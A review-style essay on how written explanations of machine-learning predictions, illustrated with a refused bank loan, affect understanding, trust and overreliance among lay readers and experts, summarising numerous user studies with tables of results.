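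The question didn't test accuracy either. The loan narrative that Martens and colleagues print wrongly describes a tenant as a homeowner. A participant could answer yes after missing such a mistake, or after noticing it but liking the rest of the story.

Another survey used pictures that an image classifier had mislabelled. For each of six pictures, 82 participants wrote their own explanation of the mistake and then compared it with GPT-4's. They found GPT-4's version at least as convincing in 75.4% of cases. When GPT-4 had no counterfactual to work from, the figure was still 66.8%, so most of the appeal didn't depend on evidence about the classifier. Participants took 68 seconds on average to write an explanation and 5 seconds to judge one, which is hardly enough time to look for a flaw.

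Martens and colleagues also surveyed 36 data scientists from their own network, who saw the SHAP values along with the narratives. The data scientists rated the narratives twice, once for their own use and once for a general audience.

| Share who agreed | Lay readers | Data scientists, own use | Data scientists, for a general audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to interpret | 92.4% | 61.1% | 91.7% |
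| More confident of understanding the prediction | 79.7% | 38.9% | 91.7% |
| Quicker to understand the prediction | 87.5% | 44.4% | 88.9% |
| Would like to use them | 92.2% | 61.1% | 83.3% |

The last column shows the data scientists' guesses about lay readers, which were fairly accurate, though they expected lay readers to gain more confidence than they did. Six data scientists saw little value in the narratives because the plot already held the same information. Five objected that the narratives relied on assumptions that might be false. Lay readers were less able to notice this because they didn't have the SHAP values to compare.

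### Right answers

The fourth survey is the most informative because its questions had right answers. Sixty-eight people played bank employees and answered the same four questions twice, once using a narrative and once using a SHAP plot, each time about a different applicant.

| Question | Correct with narrative | Correct with SHAP plot |
|---|---|---|
| Which sentence best sums up why the applicant got this assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
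| How would the decision probably change if two features rose or fell? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Would you grant the loan? (share who agreed with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The 50-point gap on the first question is good evidence that a narrative conveys the main reason to people who can't read a SHAP plot. It is weaker evidence that they understood the model. GPT-4 was prompted to end every story with a summary, so participants may only have had to match that summary to one of the answers. The second question required more than that, and the gap was 16 points. The difference on the third question could easily be due to chance.

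When asked about speed, 72.1% of the survey participants favoured the narratives, but the measured times didn't support that impression. Participants took about 10.6% longer to answer with a narrative than with a plot, though this difference wasn't significant.

### Adding text to charts

A bank can use a chart and a text together. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven kinds of explanation chart, including a LIME chart about heart attacks and a heatmap of a faulty circuit board. Each participant saw all the charts twice, once alone and once beside a text by GPT-5.6 Sol, with the two rounds in random order.

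After each chart, participants rated from 1 to 5 their agreement that they understood how the model works and that they trusted its prediction. With the text, perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and perceived trust from 3.76 to 4.01. These gains of 0.35 and 0.26 points (before rounding) are equivalent to about one answer in three rising by one point for understanding, and one in four for trust. An earlier run with 63 people and texts by GPT-4o gave similar results. Dwiyanti and colleagues had also seen laypeople's ratings rise when they added text to SHAP plots, though with only seven participants in all.

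Perceived understanding rose for all seven charts, and most for the circuit-board heatmap (0.53) and a dense SHAP plot of manufacturing data (0.41), the two that people felt they understood least without help. People who seldom used explanation tools gained the most on both ratings. Frequent users of AI and people with higher degrees gained more trust than others, but neither group reliably gained more perceived understanding.

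The participants weren't typical loan applicants, since 59% said they used explanation tools at least weekly, which few bank customers do. Only 75 of the 128 passed all the attention checks, although their results were about the same as the other participants'.

Almost all of the gain in trust went along with the gain in perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the texts may have helped people understand the charts, or may have sounded logical enough to create an illusion of understanding. Their prompt may also have contributed to the gain in trust, because it told the language model to finish with how the explanation helps real users and to include any improvements in accuracy. The circuit-board text therefore reported that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. A reader could trust the model more after reading that without understanding the chart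 any better.

The experiment had no questions with right answers, so it can't settle what lay readers understood from the explanations. Truss and colleagues themselves recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks for high-stakes uses.

### Texts about heart disease

Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues at the University of Aberdeen collected both ratings and errors in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023). They trained decision trees to predict coronary heart disease and used fixed rules to turn the trees into English. The short texts gave only the conditions that led to one patient's prediction. The long texts listed every rule in the tree that leads to a high-risk prediction, then named the one that applied to the patient. They also included a bulleted list of the features with positive SHAP values for comparison.

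Forty-nine people each read five explanations. They rated how well they understood what the model would do for another patient, and ticked the features they thought were important in the model. The error is the share of features they wrongly ticked or missed.

| Explanation | Rated understanding (0 to 1) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP list | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Short text, small tree | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Short text, larger tree | 0.67 | 0.13 |
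| Long text, small tree | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Long text, larger tree | 0.74 | 0.30 |

The differences between the ratings could be due to chance, but the long texts clearly led to more errors than the short ones. Participants made the most errors with the highest-rated text, more than four times as many as with the short text about a small tree. When Sivaprasad and colleagues grouped the 49 participants by their answers, 38 were in groups that favoured the long texts, and these groups also made more errors with the long texts.

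Many of the errors came from vocabulary. The data include several measures of cholesterol, and people often ticked the wrong one. Others came from the words "even if", which the program used when a condition seemed to contradict the prediction. In one example, Mr Bender has a high risk because of his weight and his drinking, even if he is not a heavy smoker and his cholesterol is not high. For texts like this, about half or more of the participants left out the features after "even if".

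It's easy to see why, since the sentence seems to mean that smoking made no difference. But in Mr Bender's tree, heavy smoking alone is enough for a high-risk prediction. A patient who concluded that the model doesn't use smoking would be wrong, and might not worry about taking it up again. "Your risk is high although you don't smoke heavily; heavy smoking alone would also make it high" is longer but harder to misread.

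None of the participants were reading about their own health. Nearly all were under 40, while the imaginary patients were at least 60. Real patients might read more carefully, or might be too anxious to take in the details.

### Conclusions that an explanation doesn't support

Mr Bender's text mentions smoking, but readers can also draw conclusions about things that an explanation doesn't cover at all. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people notice such gaps. They showed 200 people in the UK explanations of models that predict the risk of a chronic disease. The models were simple enough to explain exactly, so a faulty explainer couldn't have caused any misunderstanding.

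For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other. For example, a bar chart of how much each feature matters to the model overall shows which feature matters most, but not whether a higher insulin level would raise the predicted risk.

When the explanation contained enough information to judge a statement, people answered correctly 85% of the time with a plot of how two features change the prediction, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with a counterfactual in words, and 50% with a display of the whole model. When it didn't, the counterfactual had the highest accuracy, but at 39% this was little better than guessing among three options, and the other explanations did significantly worse. People understood the plot and the bar chart best and rated them easiest, but also easily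 drew conclusions from them that they didn't support.

People who understood the information in an explanation were no better at noticing what was missing from it. With the bar chart and the display of the model, those who believed the unsupported statement were also more confident than those who recognised it as unsupported. A loan applicant who feels sure of a wrong answer has little reason to ask the bank about it.

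The study can't show that text protects readers from this mistake. The counterfactual explanation was the only one written in plain sentences, but it also contained different information from the others, and each explanation had its own statements.

In *Explanation Navigator*, three of the same researchers (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) later studied how these mistakes arise and whether guidance can correct them. They first interviewed nine people about a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. One participant saw three features with negative SHAP values and reasoned that the features' own values must be low, so the applicant should increase them. But a negative SHAP value only means that the feature's present value lowered the score, and that value may already be too high. Seven of the nine assumed that the features in a counterfactual were the most important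 ones.

More information didn't reliably correct participants' mistakes. When they saw three explanations side by side, some who had misunderstood one used the other two to confirm their mistake. Many mistakes also remained when a chatbot answered each question with a suitable explanation, because its answers never made clear what was wrong with the participant's first conclusion.

The researchers therefore built Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that compares each question with a description of what the current explanation can show. If the current explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot explains why and then presents one that can.

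Researchers tested the chatbot on 316 people, who saw either SHAP charts or curves showing how one applicant's score changes as a single feature varies. A third got only the chart or curve and a short note. Another third also used a version of the chatbot that points out limits but does not explain further, and the rest used the full version. After practising on two applicants, everyone answered ten questions about two new ones without the chatbot. The right answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

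| Group | SHAP chart, answerable questions | SHAP chart, unanswerable questions | Curves, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart and short note | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that points out limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Explanation Navigator | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

With the SHAP charts, the chatbot groups' scores on the answerable questions rose. They would have fallen if the chatbots had simply taught people to answer "cannot tell" more often. But the chatbot groups spent about six minutes longer on the study, so some of the benefit may come from extra practice. The test followed immediately, so we don't know how long the benefit lasts. Even with the full version, people got more than a third of the unanswerable questions wrong.

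Ratings alone would not have shown most of this improvement. After using the full version, people recognised the limits more than twice as often but didn't find the explanations significantly easier to understand. With SHAP charts, people who had learned only about the limits rated the explanation as less detailed than people who had received no guidance did. A bank that chose its letters by customer ratings might therefore remove a useful warning.

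These results also affect how to interpret answers to the what-if question in the XAIstories survey. Martens and colleagues counted a definite answer as correct, whereas Xuan and colleagues accept only "cannot tell" for a very similar question about a SHAP chart. The stricter marking seems right, because SHAP values for one applicant don't determine what happens when a feature changes. Some of the 64.7% who were marked correct after reading a narrative may have relied on common sense, which gives the right answer when the model behaves as common sense would predict.

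Participants asked the chatbots about 12 questions each, and few applicants would do that after getting a letter. But more than three-quarters of the questions went beyond the explanation on the screen. With SHAP charts, the most common of these were about what the applicant could change. A bank can expect that question and answer it in the letter:

> Your high debts account for 35 points of your predicted risk. This does not mean that average debts would lower it by 35 points. With average debts, the model would predict a risk of 30%, and you would get the loan.

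Like the chatbot, this text rules out a false conclusion and then gives the information the applicant was probably looking for. The experiment didn't test whether a fixed paragraph works as well as a conversation, so a bank should first try the text on some applicants and ask them to predict what the model would do.

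## How do experts and lay readers differ, and can one explanation serve both?

A loan applicant mainly wants to know what to do before applying again, while a developer wants to check whether the bank's model is sound. They also start with different knowledge.

Studies of "experts" often don't separate knowledge of the subject, such as medicine or lending, from knowledge of machine learning. Most doctors don't know machine learning, and a data scientist who has just joined a bank may not know lending. A loan applicant may know neither field, but can often tell better than anyone at the bank whether the figures in the application are right.

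### Readers who know machine learning

*Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025) compared nine AI experts with eleven lay people from the researchers' own networks. The researchers took 20 exchanges from recorded conversations about credit and diabetes predictions. In each exchange, a template system had answered a user's question. A version of GPT-4 then wrote a second answer from the same information. Participants saw both answers alongside the explainer's output and rated each answer from 1 to 5. They were told to treat anything that wasn't in the given information as incorrect, even if it was plausible.

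Both groups found the language model's answers more coherent, plausible and useful than the template's. Their ratings of factual correctness were different:

| What the answer was based on | Experts: template | Experts: language model | Lay: template | Lay: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |
| Counterfactuals | 4.49 | 3.68 | 3.17 | 3.77 |
| Similar cases | 4.60 | 4.20 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
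| Background knowledge | 4.52 | 4.60 | 4.09 | 4.29 |
| All | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

Experts rated the language model 0.72 points less accurate than the template, while lay people rated it 0.20 points more accurate. The lay difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42), so the safer conclusion is that lay people didn't notice a problem that the experts did.

The experts had good reason to mark down the language model's SHAP answers. The chart's axis had been flipped so that positive bars pointed towards the favourable prediction, but the language model sometimes described the bars as if they had their usual meaning. Lay people also scored these answers lower than the template's, though Feustel and colleagues think this was because the template's answers referred to the chart and the language model's didn't.

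However, the ratings are noisy. Even among the three experts who agreed most, agreement on factual correctness was 0.02, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Only three experts and four lay people rated all 20 exchanges, and a technical fault hid some of the SHAP charts.

Knowing machine learning can also mislead people. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) showed videos of three robots to 96 students on an AI course and 83 people who knew nothing about AI or programming. The robots crossed a field of boulders and lava with identical moves. One gave reasons for its moves, another only announced them ("I will move right"), and the third displayed, without labels, the numerical scores that the robots' algorithm gives to each possible move.

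Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including how intelligent and understandable they were. Both groups ranked the robot with reasons highest overall. The AI students' odds of giving the robot with numbers a higher rank were about twice the other group's, and the reverse was true for the robot that announced its moves.

The students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements, but they thought the robot that gave numbers was more intelligent. Many expected the numbers to be useful for debugging, although only a few worked out what they meant. Some people without an AI background also took the numbers as a sign of intelligence, and one did so because the numbers were impossible for them to understand.

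Neither group's preferences reliably indicated which explanations were faithful. The favourite robot's reasons came from a program that produces plausible, human-sounding rationales. The numbers came from the algorithm itself, but readers could learn little from them without labels. A bank's developers might similarly trust a report more because it is full of decimals, so even their reports should state what each number measures.

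### Readers who know the subject

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, varied subject knowledge without recruiting specialists. They asked 96 English speakers to judge whether a neural network had read handwritten numerals correctly. Half of the numerals were ordinary ones that participants had read since childhood, and the rest were in Kannada, an Indian script unfamiliar to them. Each reading was explained with three similar images from the network's training data. Participants also saw a standard example of every numeral before they started.

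| | Familiar numerals | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct readings that participants accepted | Almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong readings that participants rejected | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of explanations for wrong readings (1–5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |

With the unfamiliar script, participants missed more than half of the network's errors but found the explanations of those errors at least as helpful as with the familiar one. Their trust in the system didn't differ significantly between the scripts. To spot a misread numeral, people have to know how much a numeral can vary before it becomes a different one, and three similar images don't show that. A loan applicant has the same difficulty with a letter describing three similar people who defaulted.

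Everyone in the experiment saw explanations, so its results can't show whether the explanations made people better or worse at finding errors. The explanations were also images rather than text. But Ford and Keane cite an experiment by Dikmen and Burns that suggests text can provide some of the missing knowledge. In that experiment, non-experts made investments with an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Those who also read why each factor matters made fewer risky investments and trusted the assistant less. Background information that a loan officer would find tedious might therefore help a lay reader question a prediction.

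People who know the subject have a different weakness, a liking for explanations that agree with them. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students whether they would recommend various image classifiers. Each classifier came with a heatmap that highlighted either the relevant part of an image or an irrelevant one, and a faithfulness score that was either very high (such as 0.95) or very low (such as 0.05). A low score means the heatmap shows almost nothing about how the classifier works.

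One task was to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on X-rays, which doctors know how to do. Another was to tell male from female monarch butterflies, which the researchers taught to the students but not to the doctors, so the students were the experts on that task. Answers ranged from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend), and the table shows how much each property of the explanation raised them.

| Readers | Heatmap highlights the relevant part: high score / low score | High faithfulness score: relevant part / irrelevant part |
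|---|---|---|
| Doctors, X-rays | +1.81 / +1.11 | +0.82 / +0.11 |
| Students, butterflies (taught) | +1.50 / +1.05 | +0.50 / +0.05 |
| Students, X-rays | +0.23 / 0.00 | +0.32 / +0.09 |
| Doctors, butterflies (not taught) | −0.10 / +0.25 | +0.45 / +0.80 |

Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on whether an explanation agrees with what they know, and lay people on whether it is faithful. The evidence about experts is strong, because agreement had a significant effect in every test. For lay people, only one of the four effects of faithfulness was significant (0.80), and it was not one of the two on X-rays. The samples were also small.

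The computer science students had just read what the score means, but a short lesson on butterfly wings was enough to make them largely ignore it. The bias therefore seems to come from knowing the subject rather than from being a doctor.

Going by agreement is sometimes right. If a faithful heatmap shows that a classifier relies on the wrong part of the lung, a doctor should reject the classifier. But when the scores were low, doctors still preferred classifiers whose heatmaps highlighted the right place, which was a mistake because those heatmaps were nearly worthless. Lay readers can also be wrong to recommend a model because its explanation is faithful, since a faithful explanation may describe a bad model.

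A loan officer would probably like a letter that gives high debts as the reason for a rejection, whether or not the explainer was reliable in that case. So it seems better for the bank to withhold explanations with very low reliability scores than to print the scores and hope the officer considers them.

### Three versions of the same refusal

An explanation is usually easier for a lay reader if it mentions fewer features, uses rounder numbers and gives familiar causes. But each of these changes can remove something an expert needs in order to check the model, such as a feature the model shouldn't use, the exact point at which a decision changes, or an odd result worth investigating.

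For the refused applicant with a 70% risk, suppose that the debts are £40,000 and the income is £18,000, while the averages are £12,350 and £31,200. If only the debts change, the predicted risk reaches the bank's 40% limit at £19,300. A developer might get this version:

> The model predicts a risk of 70% for this applicant, above the 40% limit. The baseline is 20%, which is the predicted risk for someone with average income (£31,200) and average debt (£12,350). The SHAP values show that the applicant's debt of £40,000 adds 35 points to the baseline and their income of £18,000 adds 15. The 15 points for income are an average, because low income adds 10 points at average debt and 20 points at this applicant's debt. With the same income, the applicant's predicted risk would be 40% at a debt of £19,300.

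A loan officer might read:

> The model predicts a 70% risk of default, and our limit is 40%. Debts of £40,000 are the main reason, and an income of £18,000 also raises the risk. With average debts, the risk would be 30% and we would grant the loan. With an average income but the same debts, it would be 50%, which is still too high.

And the applicant might receive this letter:

> We refused your loan mainly because our records show that you have debts of £40,000. With debts of £19,000 and no other changes, you would have got the loan. An average income alone would not have been enough. If the figure for your debts is wrong, please tell us.

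| Version | What it drops | What the reader can't do as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Advice, and any statement of what to do next | Use it as a letter to the applicant |
| Loan officer | The baseline, the SHAP values, the two effects of income and the exact turning point | Notice that income matters more at high debt, or check how the explainer treats unknown features |
| Applicant | Also the predicted risk, the limit and the income figure | See how close the decision was, or notice a mistake in the recorded income |

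The applicant's letter keeps the exact debt figure because the applicant is the person most likely to know if it is wrong, though rounding it would make the letter slightly easier to read. Leaving out the income figure is harder to defend, since the applicant could check that too. Even the developer's version covers only one applicant, and a developer would have to look at many to find out whether the model uses income sensibly.

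### When does simplification become falsehood?

All three versions leave something out, but none is false. A reasonable test is whether the text leads readers to expect something the model doesn't do, which is the idea behind simulatability. The letter passes for the changes it mentions. It would fail if it gave the debts as the only reason for the refusal, since the applicant might conclude that income doesn't matter.

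Rounding can also make a text false. If the letter gave the turning point as "about £20,000", an applicant could pay off half the debts, apply again and get another refusal, because the risk is still slightly above the limit at that level. Rounding down to £19,000 is just as easy to read and keeps the advice true, and the applicant has to pay off only £300 more than necessary.

Whether it is acceptable to reorder the features depends on the heading. A patient can change their weight but not their age, so it makes sense to list weight first under things the patient could change. Putting weight first would be false under the main reasons for the model's prediction if age had the larger effect.

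Adding detail can also mislead readers. A developer who sees only the SHAP value for income may expect income to count for the same 15 points with other applicants. The applicant's letter can't cause this mistake because it leaves the number out. Whether a simplification misleads depends on which questions the reader tries to answer with it.

### A separate text for each audience

A bank could have a language model write all three versions. Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, built such a system, XstrAI, which explains predictions of diabetes and stroke to patients, clinicians and data scientists. All three explanations use the same file, which contains the prediction, the feature values and the SHAP values. For each audience, one language model plans the text, another writes it, and a third checks it against the file and can send it back up to twice.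 In one case, the checker rejected a patient text that listed high blood pressure and gender as reasons for a positive prediction, although both had lowered the predicted risk.

A comparison of the finished texts with the file shows what each audience gets:

| | Patient | Clinician | Data scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 162 | 151 | 232 |
| Flesch–Kincaid grade | 12.1 | 17.1 | 15.7 |
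| Agreement on feature values | 0% | 100% | 99% |
| Agreement on direction of effects | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Agreement on order of importance | 79% | 99% | 99% |

Musicco and colleagues left out the feature values to keep the patient texts simple. But a patient who doesn't see the recorded weight or blood pressure can't notice a typing error in it. The change in order is also intentional, since features that people can change appear an average of 0.6 places higher in the patient texts.

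The 70% for direction is more worrying. Another language model extracted the directions from the texts, so some of the other 30% may be vague rather than false, but patients may not be able to tell the direction from vague wording either. Simpler text doesn't have to be less accurate about direction. When a single prompt just asked for a text for patients, 99% of the directions were right, and with one of the two language models the text was also easier to read (grade 10.4).

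Three language models then ranked the texts for each audience. For patients, they ranked XstrAI's texts above those from the simple prompt. They would choose XstrAI's text over the closest competitor's about 84% of the time, even though the competitor's directions were far more accurate. A hospital that relied on such rankings could choose the less faithful system.

The same three language models correctly matched every XstrAI text to its intended audience. The task was fairly easy, because they saw all three texts about a case together and had to assign one to each audience. Five people from each audience also rated a few of the texts. The lay raters gave 4.2 out of 5 for understanding what had influenced the prediction, but only 3.5 for usefulness and 3.0 for trust. Nobody rated a text written for another audience, so the study can't show that patients understand their own version better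 than the clinicians'.

People found it much harder to recognise the intended audience in an experiment reported in *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026). The experiment tested COMPASS, a system that explains plans for dividing work between robots and people, for instance on a building site. COMPASS chooses the tone, format and level of detail based on the reader's profile, earlier readers' reactions and estimates of how attentive the reader is. Five computer scientists read 72 explanations one at a time and judged whether each was for an AI expert, an expert in a field such as finance, or a non-expert. They were right 49.8% of the time for construction and 62.4% for agriculture, compared with 33% for random guessing.

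The computer scientists did worst on the explanations for non-experts, recognising 37% of them in construction and 23% in agriculture. Vázquez and colleagues suggest this is because even these texts contained terms like "Pareto optimality", which describes a plan that can't improve in one respect without getting worse in another. A casual tone doesn't help someone who doesn't know the term. But the computer scientists weren't the intended readers, and a non-expert might find a text easy even if a computer scientist can't tell who it is for.

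In a separate survey, 32 people rated an explanation, chose the tone, format and detail they wanted, and rated a new version. For the construction plans, 16 of the non-experts' 39 ratings went up and 13 went down. AI experts' ratings improved more often, with 21 of 45 going up and 10 going down. So asking readers what they want does not reliably produce a better text, at least for non-experts.

If a bank writes separate texts, it should generate them from the same file, as XstrAI does, and check each one against that file. Otherwise the loan officer and the applicant might discuss the same refusal using contradictory explanations.

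### Detail on request

A bank could put the explanations for different readers in one document, so it wouldn't have to guess which one each person needs. The applicant's letter would come first, followed by the loan officer's summary and then the developer's figures. An applicant with a background in statistics could read all of it, and a loan officer could stop after the summary.

The layers must be consistent, and the first must be true on its own because many people won't read any further. If a letter gave debts as the only reason for a refusal, many readers would miss a correction in a table on page three. The layers also need clear labels. In the survey by Vázquez and colleagues, 12 of the 19 people who got a "highly detailed" explanation of the construction plan called it a summary. A heading like "How your income affected the decision" would be more useful than "More detail".

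Readers also have to find the right layer. Dashboards are the best-studied form of detail on request, with separate tabs for the important features, individual cases and what-if questions. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) found that people often got lost in one. Many mistakes came from two questions about the most important features for a single prediction, which required people to open the right tab, select the right case and then rank the features. Even people who knew machine learning had this problem, so a well-organised letter may serve an applicant better than access to every detail.

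### Explanation as conversation

TalkToModel, the system that Slack, Krishna and colleagues compared with the dashboard, lets people ask for what they want in ordinary language. Suppose a loan officer types "What if this applicant had average debts?" The system then answers in three steps:

1. A language model translates the question into commands, which here select the applicant, set the debts to £12,350 and request a prediction.
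2. A program runs these commands on the bank's model and gets a risk of 30%.
3. A template turns the result into a sentence, such as "For this applicant, with debts of £12,350, the model predicts a 30% risk of default."

If the officer then asks "And with an average income?", the system can use the earlier conversation to identify the applicant. When someone asks for the most important features, it runs SHAP and several versions of LIME. It then slightly alters the top features in each explanation and normally picks the explanation for which this changes the prediction most.

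The language model never writes the answer, so it can't invent a number. It can still mistranslate the question, and the user then gets a correct answer to a different one. In tests on three datasets, the best version translated 64–77% of questions exactly right, but only 24–51% of those that combined commands in a way it hadn't seen in training. The template repeats the conditions in its answer, so an attentive user may notice the mistake.

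Slack and colleagues tested TalkToModel on 45 health workers, nearly all without training in machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Everyone answered ten multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient. They used TalkToModel for five questions and the dashboard for the other five.

| | Health workers: dashboard | Health workers: TalkToModel | Machine-learning group: dashboard | Machine-learning group: TalkToModel |
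|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 75% | 86% | 74% | 94% |
| Answers that were right | 66% | 92% | 63% | 100% |
| Right answers to all questions | 49% | 79% | 46% | 94% |

The last row is the product of the first two. The median time per question fell by half, from 159 to 76 seconds. So the same system worked well for both groups, even though the health workers knew little about machine learning. Of the health workers, 73% said they would be more likely to use it than the dashboard, compared with 54% of the machine-learning group. One member of the machine-learning group would almost always rather look at the data directly than get an answer within seconds.

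But the researchers supplied the questions, and the answers were facts that the system could look up. The health workers didn't have to think of what to ask, use their medical knowledge, or decide whether a prediction was right, as a doctor would in practice.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether exploring an AI system's explanations through conversation improves people's decisions. 306 participants judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy. For each applicant, they first decided alone from 11 features such as income and loan amount. They then saw the AI system's prediction, could explore explanations of it, and decided again. Some used a dashboard and others a chat interface. Both offered the same kinds of explanation, including SHAP values, counterfactuals and a tool for trying out other feature values. In one version of the chat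 interface, a language model ran the chat, so people could type questions freely.

Compared with the dashboard, conversation somewhat improved people's understanding of the AI system and made them trust it more. It also made them rely more on the system's predictions, but often when those predictions were wrong. People overrelied on the system with the dashboard too, and the language model made this worse. He et al. think the likely cause is an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. A fluent answer to every question could easily strengthen that belief.

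The two studies are compatible because someone can learn what a model does without learning whether it is right. A loan officer could ask ten questions about the applicant with the 70% risk, get ten correct answers about the model, and still not discover that the bank's debt figure is a year out of date.

When asked, TalkToModel can describe the cases that a model tends to get wrong. In one example, it lists groups of patients over 30 for whom most of the predictions are incorrect. A user who doesn't think to ask won't see that list, so if a loan applicant belongs to a group for which most predictions are wrong, the system should tell the loan officer without waiting for a question.

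## Do textual explanations lead readers to accept wrong predictions?

A loan officer who understands why the bank's model predicts a 70% risk still has to decide whether to believe it. Overreliance means accepting wrong predictions. Appropriate reliance means accepting right predictions and rejecting wrong ones. Researchers have to measure how often readers do each, because an explanation can improve one and worsen the other.

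Suppose officers review 100 applications, and the model correctly predicts for 80 of them whether the applicant would repay. If an officer rejects a prediction, the bank acts on the opposite one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 50 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 9 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Right decisions | 50 + 11 = 61 | 72 + 8 = 80 |
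| Share of accepted predictions that are wrong | 9/59 = 15% | 12/84 = 14% |

With the explanations, the officers accept 12 of the model's 20 wrong predictions instead of 9. By most other measures, the explanations work. The officers trust the model more and make 19 more right decisions, and the share of accepted predictions that are wrong falls slightly because they accept so many more right ones. A bank that looked only at average accuracy wouldn't notice the extra mistakes they accept.

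Readers' average accuracy also depends on how often the model is wrong. Researchers often choose cases so that it is wrong 30–50% of the time, which makes the average a poor guide for a bank whose model is wrong less often. The rates at which readers accept correct and wrong predictions are more useful.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study counts this as more appropriate reliance, but it found no evidence that the explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

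### Agreeing with right and wrong predictions alike

Many early studies found that explanations made people more accurate, but the model alone would have done better. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. People judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each version of each task.

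On the beer reviews, people who saw the model's answer and its confidence got 89% right, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the model alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects largely cancelled out.

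The LSAT explanations were short written arguments. One of the researchers adapted the arguments for the right answers from a preparation book and wrote the arguments for the wrong answers in the same style, so readers couldn't use the style to spot a mistake. On the book reviews, by contrast, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes there were easy for people to recognise.

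*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared textual explanations with heatmaps, which mark the important regions of an image. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with help from a model that suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. The suggestion came with a textual explanation, a heatmap, both or neither.

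Across all the X-rays, accuracy was about the same in the four conditions. But when the suggestion was wrong, people with only the text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than people with both the text and the heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than people with only the heatmap. Participants still liked the text best, giving it an average rank of 1.85 out of 4, compared with 3.11 for the heatmap. They also thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with texts, although the two were equally accurate.

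Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. When a wrong suggestion came with a relatively correct explanation, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with it than when they got no explanation. So fact-checking the explanation would not protect readers from accepting the wrong suggestion. Similarly, a loan rejection letter can correctly report an applicant's high debts and be faithful to the model, even if the applicant would have repaid.

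### The false-trust study

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (May 2026) tested readers who could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't check the answer themselves. High-school graduates judged a language model's answers to problems from India's JEE Advanced engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

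The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw the model's chain of thought, or reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of that trace. A fourth read an argument for the answer, written afterwards by another model, and a fifth read arguments for and against the answer.

False trust here is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, as in the last row of the loan table.

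| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 47% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 42% | 60% |
| Reasoning summary | 66% | 51% | 44% | 56% |
| Argument for | 74% | 58% | 44% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 41% | 60% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, only the one-sided argument increased the share of wrong answers that people accepted. That share is a better test of overreliance than the study's measure of false trust. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments both increase false trust, but by their own definition it was highest when people saw only the answer. They attribute this to readers' limited knowledge, which left people who saw only the answer hardly able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

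Readers accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against, at 47% compared with 54% when they saw the answer alone. But each condition included only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

Before seeing each answer, people said whether they knew how to solve the problem. The next table shows the share of correct judgments, with false trust in brackets.

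| What readers saw | Knew the answer | Might solve it with more time | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80% (29%) | 47% (51%) | 47% (54%) |
| Reasoning trace | 64% (33%) | 62% (41%) | 59% (44%) |
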